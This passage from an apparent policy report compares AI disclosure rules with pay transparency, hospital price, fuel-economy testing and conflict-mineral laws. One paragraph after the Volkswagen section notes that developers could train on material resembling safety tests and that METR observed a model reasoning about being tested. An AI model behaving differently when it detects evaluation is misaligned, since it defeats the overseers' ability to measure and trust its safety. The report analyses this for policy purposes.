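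Trade secrets raise a different objection. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can be property. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could then publish. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a pesticide maker had no such claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose it. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to survive such a challenge if it applies only to future models and specifies in advance exactly what developers must reveal.

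xAI used both kinds of argument when it sued California at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, which contains no exemption for trade secrets. SB 53 avoids most of this trouble by allowing redactions. The price is that a developer can remove the most informative figures, and a stricter law would have to decide which ones are too important to redact. Training compute might survive a challenge more easily than the contents of a training dataset, because a single total reveals little about how a company built its model.

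### Would a federal law override the states?

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The federal government has instead tried to discourage state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, on grounds including the First Amendment and interference with trade between states. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules, but it does not override state law the way an act of Congress can, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*.

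The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard for reporting incidents and safety measures, since the leading developers operate in all three states. Congress may now act too. The firm's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that the November elections produced large majorities in Congress that promise federal legislation on AI.

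A federal law overrides a state law if Congress says so, if a company cannot obey both, or if Congress evidently meant to regulate the whole subject. Companies could still obey the state laws under the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November, or under the quarterly reports on automated research that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. For example, a developer could wait 60 days before letting a new model work on its successor and still publish a framework in California. Whether such a federal law replaced the state rules would therefore depend mostly on whether Congress added a clause saying so. Companies tired of meeting three sets of deadlines will ask for that clause.

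The states have partly prepared for a federal law. New York's regulator can let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state one, if the federal rule is at least as strict and the state receives copies. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law also required independent audits of at least the same standard. These clauses protect the states' standards only as long as Congress lets the states decide whether to accept federal compliance. If Congress required developers to publish only a short list of facts about their models and barred the states from requiring more, developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks or audit reports under state law, and the public would get fewer disclosures than it does now.

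## What happened when employers had to publish pay ranges?

The AI laws in force require developers to report so few numbers that there is little evidence yet of how they would do it. Pay disclosure laws provide some evidence. Employers have had to state pay in job advertisements in Colorado since 1 January 2021 and in New York City since 1 November 2022. These employers know the figure, and many would rather not publish it. Both laws let them give a range and set no limit on its width.

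### What the laws require

The table below draws on the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion ("INFO") #9* (2021) and the New York City Commission on Human Rights' *Salary Transparency in Job Advertisements* (2022). The size of Colorado's fines comes from Arnold, Quach and Taska's *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (2025).

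| | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Any with at least one employee in the state | Any with four or more employees, at least one of them in the city, or with one domestic worker |
| Jobs covered | Work in Colorado, and remote work | Work that someone could do at least partly in the city, including from home |
| What to publish | Pay or a range, with a general description of bonuses and benefits | Minimum and maximum base pay |
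| Enforcer | Department of Labor and Employment | Commission on Human Rights |
| Penalty | $500 to $10,000 per posting | None for a first violation fixed within 30 days; otherwise up to $250,000 |

New York requires employers to publish a range they believe "in good faith" they would pay, and Colorado has a similar rule. An employer in Colorado can't advertise a junior accountant's job at $70,000 to $100,000 just because its senior accountants earn the top of that range. But it can use the same range if it advertises for "an accountant" and would hire at either level. An employer can therefore legally publish a wider range by merging two jobs into one advertisement.

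Both tests depend on what the employer believed, so a false range is hard to prove from the advertisement alone. Colorado makes this somewhat easier by requiring employers to keep records of each employee's job description and pay, which an investigator can compare with the range. Both places also ban ranges with no top or no bottom, such as "$15 per hour and up", and this ban is simpler to enforce.

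Neither government has punished employers much. Colorado's officials usually write to an employer before they consider a fine. By October 2024 they had received 1,747 complaints and collected $238,000, or about $136 per complaint. The New York City Council found that the city's commission had closed 27 cases it had opened on its own initiative and had not announced the outcome of any. The commission's legal staff fell from 29 to 13 between 2019 and 2023. None of the commission's cases had yet led to a financial penalty when The National Law Review looked at them.

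### Very wide ranges

Less than a day after New York City's pay transparency law took effect, *NYC companies quickly find ways around new pay transparency legislation* (Hogan, 2022) listed employers whose pay ranges were too wide to be useful. The Wall Street Journal advertised for reporters and producers at $40,000 to $160,000. Citigroup advertised several jobs at $0 to $2 million, which it blamed on a computer glitch and corrected to $59,340 to $149,320. Fortune (2022) reported that Bloomberg News analysed more than 400 openings and found a compliance director's job at Wells Fargo with a range of $173,300 to $359,000.

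An employer can have an honest reason for posting a wide range. Amazon, which advertised technology jobs at $88,400 to $185,000, explained that pay varies with location and experience. The commission would not tell Hogan whether it considered such broad ranges to be in good faith.

Zhao (2022), in *A First Glimpse into the Impact of Pay Transparency*, measured the change across the whole city using listings on Glassdoor, the jobs website where he is chief economist. The median pay range widened from $10,000 at the start of October 2022 to about $20,000 six weeks later.

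Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements from tens of thousands of websites, found much less widening. Taska (2022), in *Pay Transparency is the Law in New York. Is It Being Broken?*, reported that New York City's average pay range grew from 27 to 31 per cent of the minimum salary in the law's first ten days. In June 2024 Hatton, McKeever and Nitschke (2024), in *Pay Transparency is the Law. Is It Being Broken?*, found that the city's ranges had fluctuated more before the law than after it. They also found that ranges had narrowed in Colorado, Rhode Island and Maryland. But only Colorado's result is evidence about laws that require employers to post pay, because Rhode Island and Maryland at the time required employers to disclose it only when asked.

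The findings from Glassdoor and Lightcast can both be true, because the law changed which jobs showed their pay. Over the six weeks Zhao studied, the share of New York listings that showed pay rose from 30 to 60 per cent. In finance it rose from 5 to 37 per cent, and well-paid jobs like those in finance tend to have wide ranges. For example, if five advertisements have ranges $0, $8,000, $10,000, $20,000 and $35,000 wide, the median width is $10,000. If a bank then publishes two ranges for the first time, $35,000 and $40,000 wide, the median rises to $20,000, although no employer has widened a range.

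Zhao's own figures show the same pattern when he separates the jobs by salary.

| Salary | Median width in October 2022 | Change by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $40,000 | $0 (a single figure) | None |
| $40,001–$70,000 | $8,000 | Up 6 per cent |
| $70,001–$100,000 | $15,000 | Up 27 per cent |
| $100,001–$200,000 | $35,000 | Up 19 per cent |
| Above $200,000 | $75,000 | Down 4 per cent |

None of these medians came close to doubling, and the one for the best-paid jobs fell. Lightcast also measures width relative to salary, whereas Zhao measures it in dollars. Ranges of $50,000 to $60,000 and $150,000 to $180,000 are $10,000 and $30,000 wide, but both widths are 20 per cent of the minimum. Adding well-paid jobs can therefore raise the median width in dollars and leave Lightcast's measure almost unchanged.

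Some employers probably widened their ranges, but very wide ones stayed rare. The New York City Council analysed more than 60,000 advertisements from late 2023 and found that the maximum was less than double the minimum in 97 per cent of the stated ranges. This is a generous test, because a range of $92,000 to $171,000, which Verizon had advertised for a manager in Brooklyn, would pass it.

He and Upmanyu (2026), in *Effects of Pay Transparency Laws on the Labor Market*, checked whether wide ranges cancelled out the benefit of having more advertisements with pay. They gave each advertisement a score:

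score = 1 − (top of range − midpoint) ÷ midpoint

An advertisement that gives a single pay figure scores 1, and one that gives no pay information scores 0. The Wall Street Journal's range scores 0.4. Citigroup's range of $0 to $2 million also scores 0.

He and Upmanyu compared Colorado, California and Washington State with states that had no such law. The laws raised the share of advertisements that showed pay by about 25 percentage points and the typical score, which is discounted for the width of the range, by about 21, so most of the new information remained after this discount. Among the advertisements that showed pay, single figures became less common, but the ranges did not become significantly wider.

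### Ranges that understate the pay

A narrow pay range can still be false. Personnel managers and consultants quoted in *Employers are putting artificially low salaries on job postings* (Green and Boyle, 2022) describe companies posting a maximum below the most they would pay. These companies worry that every applicant will ask for the top figure, or that existing staff will see it and demand a raise.

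Justin Hampton, founder of the salary-data company CompTool, said that the top of a pay range is normally 40 to 60 per cent above the bottom. In more than 12 million job listings he had compiled, it was only about 28 per cent above. A job that really pays $50,000 to $80,000 might therefore be advertised at $50,000 to $64,000. This is weak evidence, because the normal range is Hampton's own estimate, and an employer that plans to hire somebody inexperienced has an honest reason to advertise only the lower part of its range.

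Lowballing also makes the evidence on the width of pay ranges harder to interpret. Cutting the advertised maximum from $80,000 to $64,000 raises an advertisement's score on He and Upmanyu's measure from 0.77 to 0.88. A study of advertisements alone would therefore count the less honest advertisement as more informative.

### Remote jobs closed to Coloradans

Some employers tried to avoid Colorado's law by offering remote jobs to people everywhere in the United States except Colorado. The Colorado Sun (2021) reported that a website run by the software engineer Aaron Batilo listed nearly 100 such employers, including Airbnb, Nike and IBM. The alcohol delivery company Drizly advertised for an engineer who could work anywhere "with the exception of Colorado". Johnson & Johnson used a similar exclusion for senior managers, according to *Why some employers are avoiding remote workers in Colorado*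 (Becker's Hospital Review).

Colorado's labour standards division responded on 21 July 2021 with guidance that the law covers a remote job even if the advertisement bars Coloradans, as long as the employer has anyone working in the state. In its *Notice Regarding Labor Law Compliance* (2021), the state's labour department told employers to comply if their remote postings omitted pay. Under the state's reading of the law, an employer with staff in Colorado therefore couldn't avoid publishing pay by excluding Coloradans. Yet HR Dive (2022) named six companies that excluded them in November 2022, including eBay and Spotify.

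The practice was probably rare. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Equal Pay for Equal Work* puts it at less than 1 per cent of remote postings. The department has an interest in reporting a low number, but Arnold and colleagues also found no fall in the number of jobs advertised in Colorado. Where it did happen, it harmed the job seekers whom the law was meant to help. An AI developer could similarly keep a model out of a state to avoid publishing figures that the state required.

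### Advertisements without any pay

Many employers left pay out of their job advertisements even after Colorado's law required it. About 35 per cent of the state's advertisements showed pay in 2020. The share rose to around 50 per cent when the law took effect and reached almost 70 per cent within a year. According to a state notice that Arnold and colleagues cite, compliance was over 80 per cent by late 2023.

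Small employers mostly published pay for all their jobs or for none, while large ones chose which jobs to publish it for. Fewer than half of advertisements in the best-paid tenth of occupations included pay in 2021, compared with about 65 per cent in the worst-paid tenth. Arnold and colleagues think this is because employers want to stay free to bargain over high salaries. If so, the law worked least well where employers had the most to lose by publishing.

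In New York, the City Council found that 11 per cent of advertisements on the jobs website Indeed and 44 per cent of those on Google for Jobs did not state pay. Some of these employers had complied. The city's public hospitals, for example, showed pay on their own website, but 300 of their 374 advertisements on Indeed lacked it, probably because Indeed lost the figures when it copied the postings. Of the pay ranges that were stated, 3 per cent had a maximum at least double the minimum, well below even the 11 per cent of Indeed advertisements with no pay.

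A missing pay range is much easier to police than a false one, because a computer can find it and nobody has to judge what the employer believed. But the public cares more about false ranges. The commission told the Council that people who suspect a range was posted in bad faith are the most interested in filing complaints, while those who see no range are usually content to submit a tip.

### Effects on pay

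Arnold and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on pay, comparing the change in Colorado with the change in other states over the same period. They used advertisements from 2020 and 2021, and tracked the same occupation at the same employer in the same county. Posted pay rose by 3.6 per cent more in Colorado than elsewhere, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.8 per cent. When they tracked employers but not occupations, the figure was 7.3 per cent, because the law had also led employers to publish pay for better-paid jobs.

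Because posted pay can rise without anybody earning more, Arnold and colleagues also examined salaries workers had reported to Glassdoor, and found that these rose 1.3 per cent relative to other states. Government payroll records showed the same increase for all the state and city posting laws that took effect before July 2024. Employers that had always published their pay raised it too, which suggests they had to compete harder once workers could compare more offers.

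Colorado's law took effect during the pandemic and also made employers tell staff about promotions, so publishing pay ranges may not account for the whole 3.6 per cent rise in posted pay. The increase in the state's minimum wage on the same day is a less likely explanation, because the result held for jobs that already paid well above the minimum. A study by He and Upmanyu found similar rises in posted pay, of 3.8 per cent in Colorado and 3.6 per cent in California and Washington, where the laws began two years later. The size of the effect on actual earnings in Colorado is still uncertain, because He and Upmanyu estimated an increase of 3.2 to 4.4 per cent, while Arnold and colleagues estimated 1.3 per cent.

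Colorado's legislators mainly wanted the law to narrow the gap between men's and women's pay, but there is little sign that it did. *Combating Inequality with Transparency?* (Brown and Fullagar, 2024) compared new hires in Colorado with those in a weighted mix of other states, mostly Minnesota and Utah, that had closely resembled Colorado before the law. The gap was larger in Colorado than in the mix in every quarter studied after the law began, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

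### How applicants read a wide range

Wide ranges might work against women in particular. Foster School of Business' *New Research* describes an experiment in which Darren Bernard and two doctoral students at the University of Washington asked people on an online survey site to imagine they were looking for a job. Some saw a job that paid $39,100 to $43,200, and others saw one that paid $26,800 to $55,500. Both ranges have a midpoint of $41,150, so a reader who assumed the middle of the range, like the naive players in the Munich experiment, would have found the jobs equally attractive.

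Men were about equally willing to apply whether the posted pay range was wide or narrow. Women were significantly less willing to apply when it was wide. They were more likely than men to read a wide range as a sign that the company paid people unequally, and this mattered more to their decision than to men's.

The applicants were imaginary, so real ones might behave differently. The wide range in the experiment would also have been among the widest 3 per cent in New York, so this effect can't explain much of the overall pay gap. Still, an employer with a very wide range may lose good applicants.

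### How lawmakers responded

Justin Brannan, a co-sponsor of New York's law, said on the day it took effect that the council would have to amend it if employers started posting ranges like $60,000 to $110,000. The council's later review made the milder recommendation that the commission either announce that it would investigate ranges above a certain width first or require employers to justify them.

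Washington State's law deals with lowballing more directly. Green and Boyle report that employers there must disclose the full range for a job, even if they plan to pay the next person less than the maximum. Recruiters sued on First Amendment grounds to stop Colorado's rules, but in June 2021 a federal judge refused to halt enforcement, according to Colorado Politics' *Companies avoid hiring remote workers from Colorado* (2021). The state replaced those rules with broader ones in July 2024. Employers must now also explain how staff can progress and notify them after choosing a candidate, according to the law firm Fennemore.

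Ontario has gone furthest in limiting the width of advertised pay ranges. Since 1 January 2026, employers with at least 25 employees have had to advertise a range no more than $50,000 wide, as BNN Bloomberg's *The death of the salary guessing game* (2026) reports. Officials can check this without establishing what the employer believed. But a cap in dollars is too loose for low salaries and may be too tight for high ones. It allows a range of $40,000 to $90,000, whose top is more than double its bottom, but forbids $140,000 to $195,000, whose top is only 39 per cent higher than its bottom. A cap on the ratio of top to bottom would treat the two more evenly. Neither kind of cap would stop an employer from posting a narrow range that is too low.

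### What the job offer reveals

Applicants learn the true pay from the offer, before accepting the job, which limits what an employer can gain from a misleading range. If an employer advertises $60,000 to $110,000 and offers $62,000, an applicant who wanted $90,000 can refuse, and the employer will have wasted its own time as well as the applicant's.

A job offer is less likely to expose a range that understates the pay. Suppose a company would pay up to $80,000 but advertises a maximum of $64,000, and an applicant asks for $64,000 and gets it. The offer matches the advertisement, so she has no reason to suspect she could have had more. She may find out later from a colleague or the company's internal pay scale. Melanie Naranjo, who runs personnel at the training company Ethena, told Green and Boyle that employers lose their workers' trust when this happens.

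A job applicant learns the actual pay when an offer arrives, but the buyer of an AI model may never learn the exact figure behind a published failure rate of "1 to 30 per cent". Using the model might reveal a common failure, but not a rare and dangerous one. A vague or false safety figure could therefore mislead people for much longer than a false pay range does, and the fairly good results of the pay laws probably overstate what a similar rule would achieve in AI.

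## How did hospitals and carmakers publish figures that told readers little?

When an employer publishes a useless pay range, it does so mostly by choice, because it usually knows what it would pay for the job. Hospitals and carmakers had a better excuse for publishing uninformative figures. The price of an operation and the fuel consumption of a car depend on circumstances, which regulators had either left unspecified or set unrealistically.

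### What hospitals had to publish

American hospitals used to treat the prices they negotiated with insurers as confidential. Since January 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes, has required hospitals to publish them. Each hospital must post a computer-readable file covering everything it provides, and a simpler list of prices for at least 300 services that patients can schedule in advance, such as a colonoscopy. The file must give the list price, the discounted price for people who pay cash, the price negotiated with each insurer, and the lowest and highest negotiated prices.

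CMS hoped that insurers and employers would use the files to bargain for lower prices. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, explains why few of them could. Some hospitals posted no file, or required a password to download it. Hospitals had no standard format until July 2024, so one might put in columns what another put in rows. Many cells were blank or marked "n/a", which could mean that the hospital did not offer the service, had agreed no dollar price for it, or had not filled in the cell. Some prices looked wrong, such as knee replacements at more than $1 million.

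A standard format could not make prices fully comparable, because hospitals do not all charge by the same unit. Suppose one hospital charges an insurer $30,000 for a knee replacement, another charges $9,000 for each day of the stay, and a third charges 60 per cent of its list prices for whatever the patient uses. The second hospital is cheaper than the first for a three-day stay but more expensive for a four-day stay. The third does not know its price until the patient goes home. If it leaves the cell blank, it isn't necessarily hiding anything, because its contract does not contain the number the rule requires. CMS officials told GAO that they have no authority over how hospitals set their prices, so they could not simplify the contracts.

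### The price of $999,999,999

From January 2025, CMS required hospitals with percentage or formula prices to add an "estimated allowed amount", the average amount they had received for the service in the past. A hospital that had just signed a contract with a new insurer might have no past payments to average. CMS recommended entering 999999999 in such cases, which it expected to be rare.

CMS's *Updated Hospital Price Transparency Guidance Implementing the President’s Executive Order* (2025) reports that the agency examined the files of 68 large hospitals in February 2025. It found the code 999999999 at least once in 63 per cent of them, and 38 per cent used it for more than nine tenths of their estimated amounts. The requirement was less than two months old, so some hospitals may not have finished their calculations. But a large hospital is unlikely to have no payment history for nine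 tenths of these prices, and many were probably using the code to avoid the work.

Anyone who averaged prices of $1,000, $1,200 and $999,999,999 without noticing that the last figure was a code would get more than $333 million. But no careful reader would mistake the code for a price, so it did less harm than an invented figure of $1,400 would have done.

In May 2025 CMS told hospitals to stop using the code and enter the average payment from the previous 12 months. If a hospital had not provided the service in that time, it had to enter the price it expected to charge and note that there had been "zero instances". This was a much better way to handle missing data, because readers got an estimate and a warning that it wasn't based on recent payments.

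### How many hospitals complied

CMS officials estimated that the share of hospitals in full compliance rose from 27 per cent in February 2021 to 70 per cent in November 2022. A few months later, PatientRightsAdvocate.org, which campaigns for open prices, reviewed 2,000 hospitals and found 24.5 per cent compliant. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has its own interest because it represents hospitals, compared the two figures and blamed the lower one on flawed analysis by outsiders "that have their own agenda".

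Federal inspectors had less reason to favour either answer. HHS OIG's *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* reports that 37 hospitals in a random sample of 100 broke the rule. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the inspectors estimated that 46 per cent of the 5,879 hospitals subject to the rule were breaking it.

The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what counts as compliance. CMS checks mainly that a file contains each type of information, and does not routinely check that it covers every service and insurer or that the prices are right. The campaigners fail a hospital whose prices are significantly incomplete, which was the most common fault in their February 2024 review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *34.5% of hospitals complying with price transparency rule, report says*.

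The campaigners' compliance rate fell from 34.5 per cent in that review to 21 per cent in the next, and 449 hospitals went from compliant to noncompliant, according to PatientRightsAdvocate.org's *Just 21% of U.S. hospitals complying with federal price transparency rule*. CMS had introduced its standard format between the two reviews, so some of these hospitals may have published no less than before but failed a harder test. By September 2026 the rate had reached 49.4 per cent, the highest so far, according to the group's *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026).

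Even so, PatientRightsAdvocate.org found in *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule* that only 18 per cent of the hospitals published dollar prices for at least half of their items and services. Many of the others gave formulas that a patient could not work out without more information. At least three in ten hospitals therefore met the campaigners' strict standard while giving no dollar price for most of what they sell.

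The price a hospital publishes may also differ from the one it quotes by telephone. In *Comparison of Hospital Online Price and Telephone Price for Shoppable Services*, by Thomas, Flaherty and colleagues, callers posing as patients asked hospitals for the cash price of a brain scan and of a vaginal birth. The telephone prices correlated poorly with those on the hospitals' websites. The two prices for the scan differed by at least half at 12 hospitals, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *Hospital Prices Online Are Not Aligned With Prices Offered via Telephone*. Two hospitals listed the scan at $2,000 online and asked for more than $5,000 by telephone, Healthcare Dive reports. The study can't show which price a patient would have paid, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that hospitals often don't know their own prices.

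### The 2026 rules

CMS later replaced the estimated average. Under rules it has enforced since 1 April 2026, a hospital with a percentage or formula price must publish the median payment it received, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the number of payments used to calculate them. CMS's *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) requires these figures to come from payment records covering the 12 to 15 months before the hospital posts the file.

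Suppose an insurer paid for the same scan 11 times, at $700, $800, $900, $1,000, $1,000, $1,100, $1,200, $1,300, $1,500, $2,000 and $10,500. The average is $2,000, although only one payment was higher. The median is $1,100, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are $800 and $2,000. The median and percentiles show what a typical scan costs and how much the cost varies. The range between the percentiles is determined by past payments and a fixed calculation, whereas an employer can choose how wide a pay range to advertise.

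The file must also state that its contents are true, accurate and complete to the best of the hospital's knowledge, and name the chief executive or another responsible senior official. Naming an official is a weaker commitment than a signed certificate, which CMS has been able to demand since 2024, but only from a hospital it is investigating.

Enforcement has been light. CMS told GAO in 2024 that it had never fined a hospital for incomplete or inaccurate data. In February 2026 it issued its 28th fine of any kind, charging a hospital with fewer than 30 beds $51,615 for 155 days, or $333 a day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Indiana hospital fined for alleged price transparency violations* (2026). CMS then warned more than 500 hospitals between April and June, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration warns more than 500 hospitals to provide more price information*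 (2026). The campaigners' September review still counted 28 fined hospitals, so the warnings had apparently not led to any fines by then.

That October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, also warned two dozen hospital operators that incomplete or misleading prices could break the law (Hughes, 2026, *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals*). This could matter more than another warning from CMS because it covers wrong prices as well as missing ones.

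GAO suggested two inexpensive ways to find wrong prices. CMS could check the prices published by a random sample of hospitals against the hospitals' records. It could also compare hospitals' files with those of insurers, which have had to publish the same negotiated prices since 2022, because a mismatch would show that at least one file is wrong.

Most of the trouble with hospital prices arose because the rule required hospitals to publish a quantity it had not defined. Contracts differ so much that "the price of a knee replacement" has no single meaning. The 2026 rule is an improvement, even if hospitals still comply reluctantly, because it requires the amounts that insurers paid last year, which are clearly defined and recorded.

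### Fuel consumption in the laboratory

European regulators specified the test for a car's fuel consumption second by second. Since the early 2000s, car dealers in the European Union have had to display the official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions of every new model. Many countries base car taxes on the emissions figure, and a 2009 EU law limited the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with fines for exceeding it. Carmakers therefore had strong reasons to want low figures.

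The fuel-use figure came from a laboratory test. A driver followed a set pattern of speeds with the car on rollers, and technicians calculated fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust. The pattern used until 2017, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, reached 120 km/h only briefly, and had its air conditioning off. Most people accelerate harder and spend longer at high speeds. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so it is four times as great at 120 km/h as at 60.

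A laboratory cycle tests every car on rollers under the same conditions, whereas traffic or wind can change the results of a road test. Buyers can compare cars fairly even if every figure is too low, as long as all are too low by a similar proportion. But carmakers know the cycle in advance and can design for it. They fitted systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, which helped a great deal in a test where the car stood still for about a quarter of the time.

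The rules also let carmakers make choices that improved their figures. The laboratory rollers have to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, which the carmaker measured by letting the car coast to a stop on a track. The carmaker could pick a smooth track and low-resistance tyres. It could also start the laboratory test with a full battery, and then declare a result up to 4 per cent lower than the one it measured.

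The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared the official figures with the fuel use that drivers and leasing companies had recorded for about a million cars. It measured the gap as

gap = (real consumption − official consumption) ÷ official consumption

The gap between official and actual fuel consumption for new cars was about 8 per cent in 2001 and about 40 per cent by the mid-2010s. A car with an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres would actually have used about 5.4 litres in 2001 and 7 litres by the later date. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but their habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain a fivefold increase.

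The growth of the gap did more damage than its size, because it made progress look much faster than it was. The official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015, a drop of 29 per cent. Adding 8 per cent to the 2001 figure and 40 per cent to the 2015 figure gives about 184 and 168 grams, a drop of only 9 per cent. On this rough calculation, about two thirds of the official improvement occurred only in laboratory tests.

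### Volkswagen's defeat software

Volkswagen's fraud mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, exhaust gases that damage the lungs. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published these results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems until September 2015, when it admitted the truth to regulators.

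About 11 million of Volkswagen's cars worldwide contained software that detected emissions tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

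The carmakers that chose smooth tracks and good tyres were doing what the test rules allowed, and a regulator who read those rules could work out roughly how much they gained. Volkswagen's cars had software that changed how they behaved when it detected a test, and the company concealed it although American law required it to be declared. Some cases were less clear. Many European diesels reduced their pollution controls in cool weather, which carmakers said protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against software that did this below 15°C, partly because much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year.

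Punishing fraud would have done little about the fuel figures, since most of the gap between test results and real-world fuel use was legal. An AI developer could similarly train a model, lawfully, on material resembling a published safety test, much as carmakers designed engines for the driving cycle. A model may also behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in a test.

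### A new test and a meter in every car

The EU began to replace the old driving cycle in September 2017. The new one lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and reaches 131 km/h. Cars must also pass a test for nitrogen oxides on public roads, where they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption for new cars in Germany was about 8 per cent in 2018, far below its peak, but had grown to about 14 per cent by 2022. Carmakers may be learning to design for the new cycle as they did for the old one.

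Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled. Carmakers and vehicle inspectors send the readings to the European Commission. Its first large set of results, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars used about 20 per cent more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and a battery that drivers can charge, emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures. Those figures were calculated as if people charged their cars far more often than they do, and the EU has been correcting the calculation in stages since 2025.

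A carmaker cannot prepare for the meter as it can for a test, because the meter records every journey. Unless the carmaker tampers with the meter, it can get a better reading only by building a car that uses less fuel. However, the meter does not measure nitrogen oxides, so it would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

### Minerals of unknown origin

Since 2013, companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to try to find out whether any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold their products need came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country. Sales of these minerals had funded armed groups there. A phone maker typically sends questionnaires to its suppliers, which ask their own suppliers, and so on back to the smelter, where ore from many mines may be mixed together.

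For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, the rule let companies describe their products as "DRC conflict undeterminable". The Government Accountability Office examined a sample of the first reports and estimated that about two thirds of the companies that had looked into their supply chains could not determine where the minerals came from. None could say whether its purchases had benefited armed groups. Nobody can measure the accuracy of these reports, because they gave no answer to check.

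The rule later became weaker. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement that companies say their products had "not been found to be" conflict free, ruling that it violated free speech. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the more thorough part of the investigation.

Many companies that said they did not know were probably telling the truth. But the rule gave them little reason to find out, because a company that searched hard and discovered a link to an armed group would look worse than one that sent a few questionnaires and gave up. An AI developer that could write "not assessed" beside a dangerous capability would have the same incentive not to look. Some companies did list the smelters they had identified, so readers could at least see how far each had traced its metal.

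## Have disclosure laws made anything safer?

Economists have tested whether disclosure laws improve safety in restaurants, mines, water supplies, gas wells and factories, usually by comparing firms or places covered by a law with others that were not. Some found clear improvements, but the most famous result, a fall in food poisoning, did not hold up when researchers re-examined it.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

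Fung, Graham and Weil treat the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows as a model of good disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. In response, the county voted within a month to make restaurants display the results of inspections it had carried out for years. Inspectors start from 100 points and deduct, for example, 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A.

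Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), had unusually good data: the result of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, mostly because the county changed its scoring rules, but Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points of the rise to mandatory grades. Before the grades, a change in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

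Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They estimated that the grades had cut admissions by 20 per cent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019) at first accepted this result. While designing a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, they realised that hospital admissions fluctuate too much for such a trial to detect even a 20 per cent fall. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected hospital data going back to 1983 and laboratory reports of illness from 1990.

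The data showed a large outbreak of salmonella across Southern California in the mid-1990s, which investigators traced mainly to one egg ranch. Illness was already falling when Los Angeles began grading restaurants, and it also fell in places without grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by about 40 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

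Jin and Leslie's approach resembles this calculation:

effect = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The second bracket removes the effect of anything that changed digestive illness in general. Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", because the outbreak had hit it too. They measured changes on a logarithmic scale, on which −0.19 is a fall of about 17 per cent. Food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is then (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or about 0.01, which is practically nothing. Jin and Leslie's equation still gave a large benefit with these data, because it assumed that both kinds of illness had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. It gave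 a benefit of similar size even when Ho and colleagues pretended that the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998.

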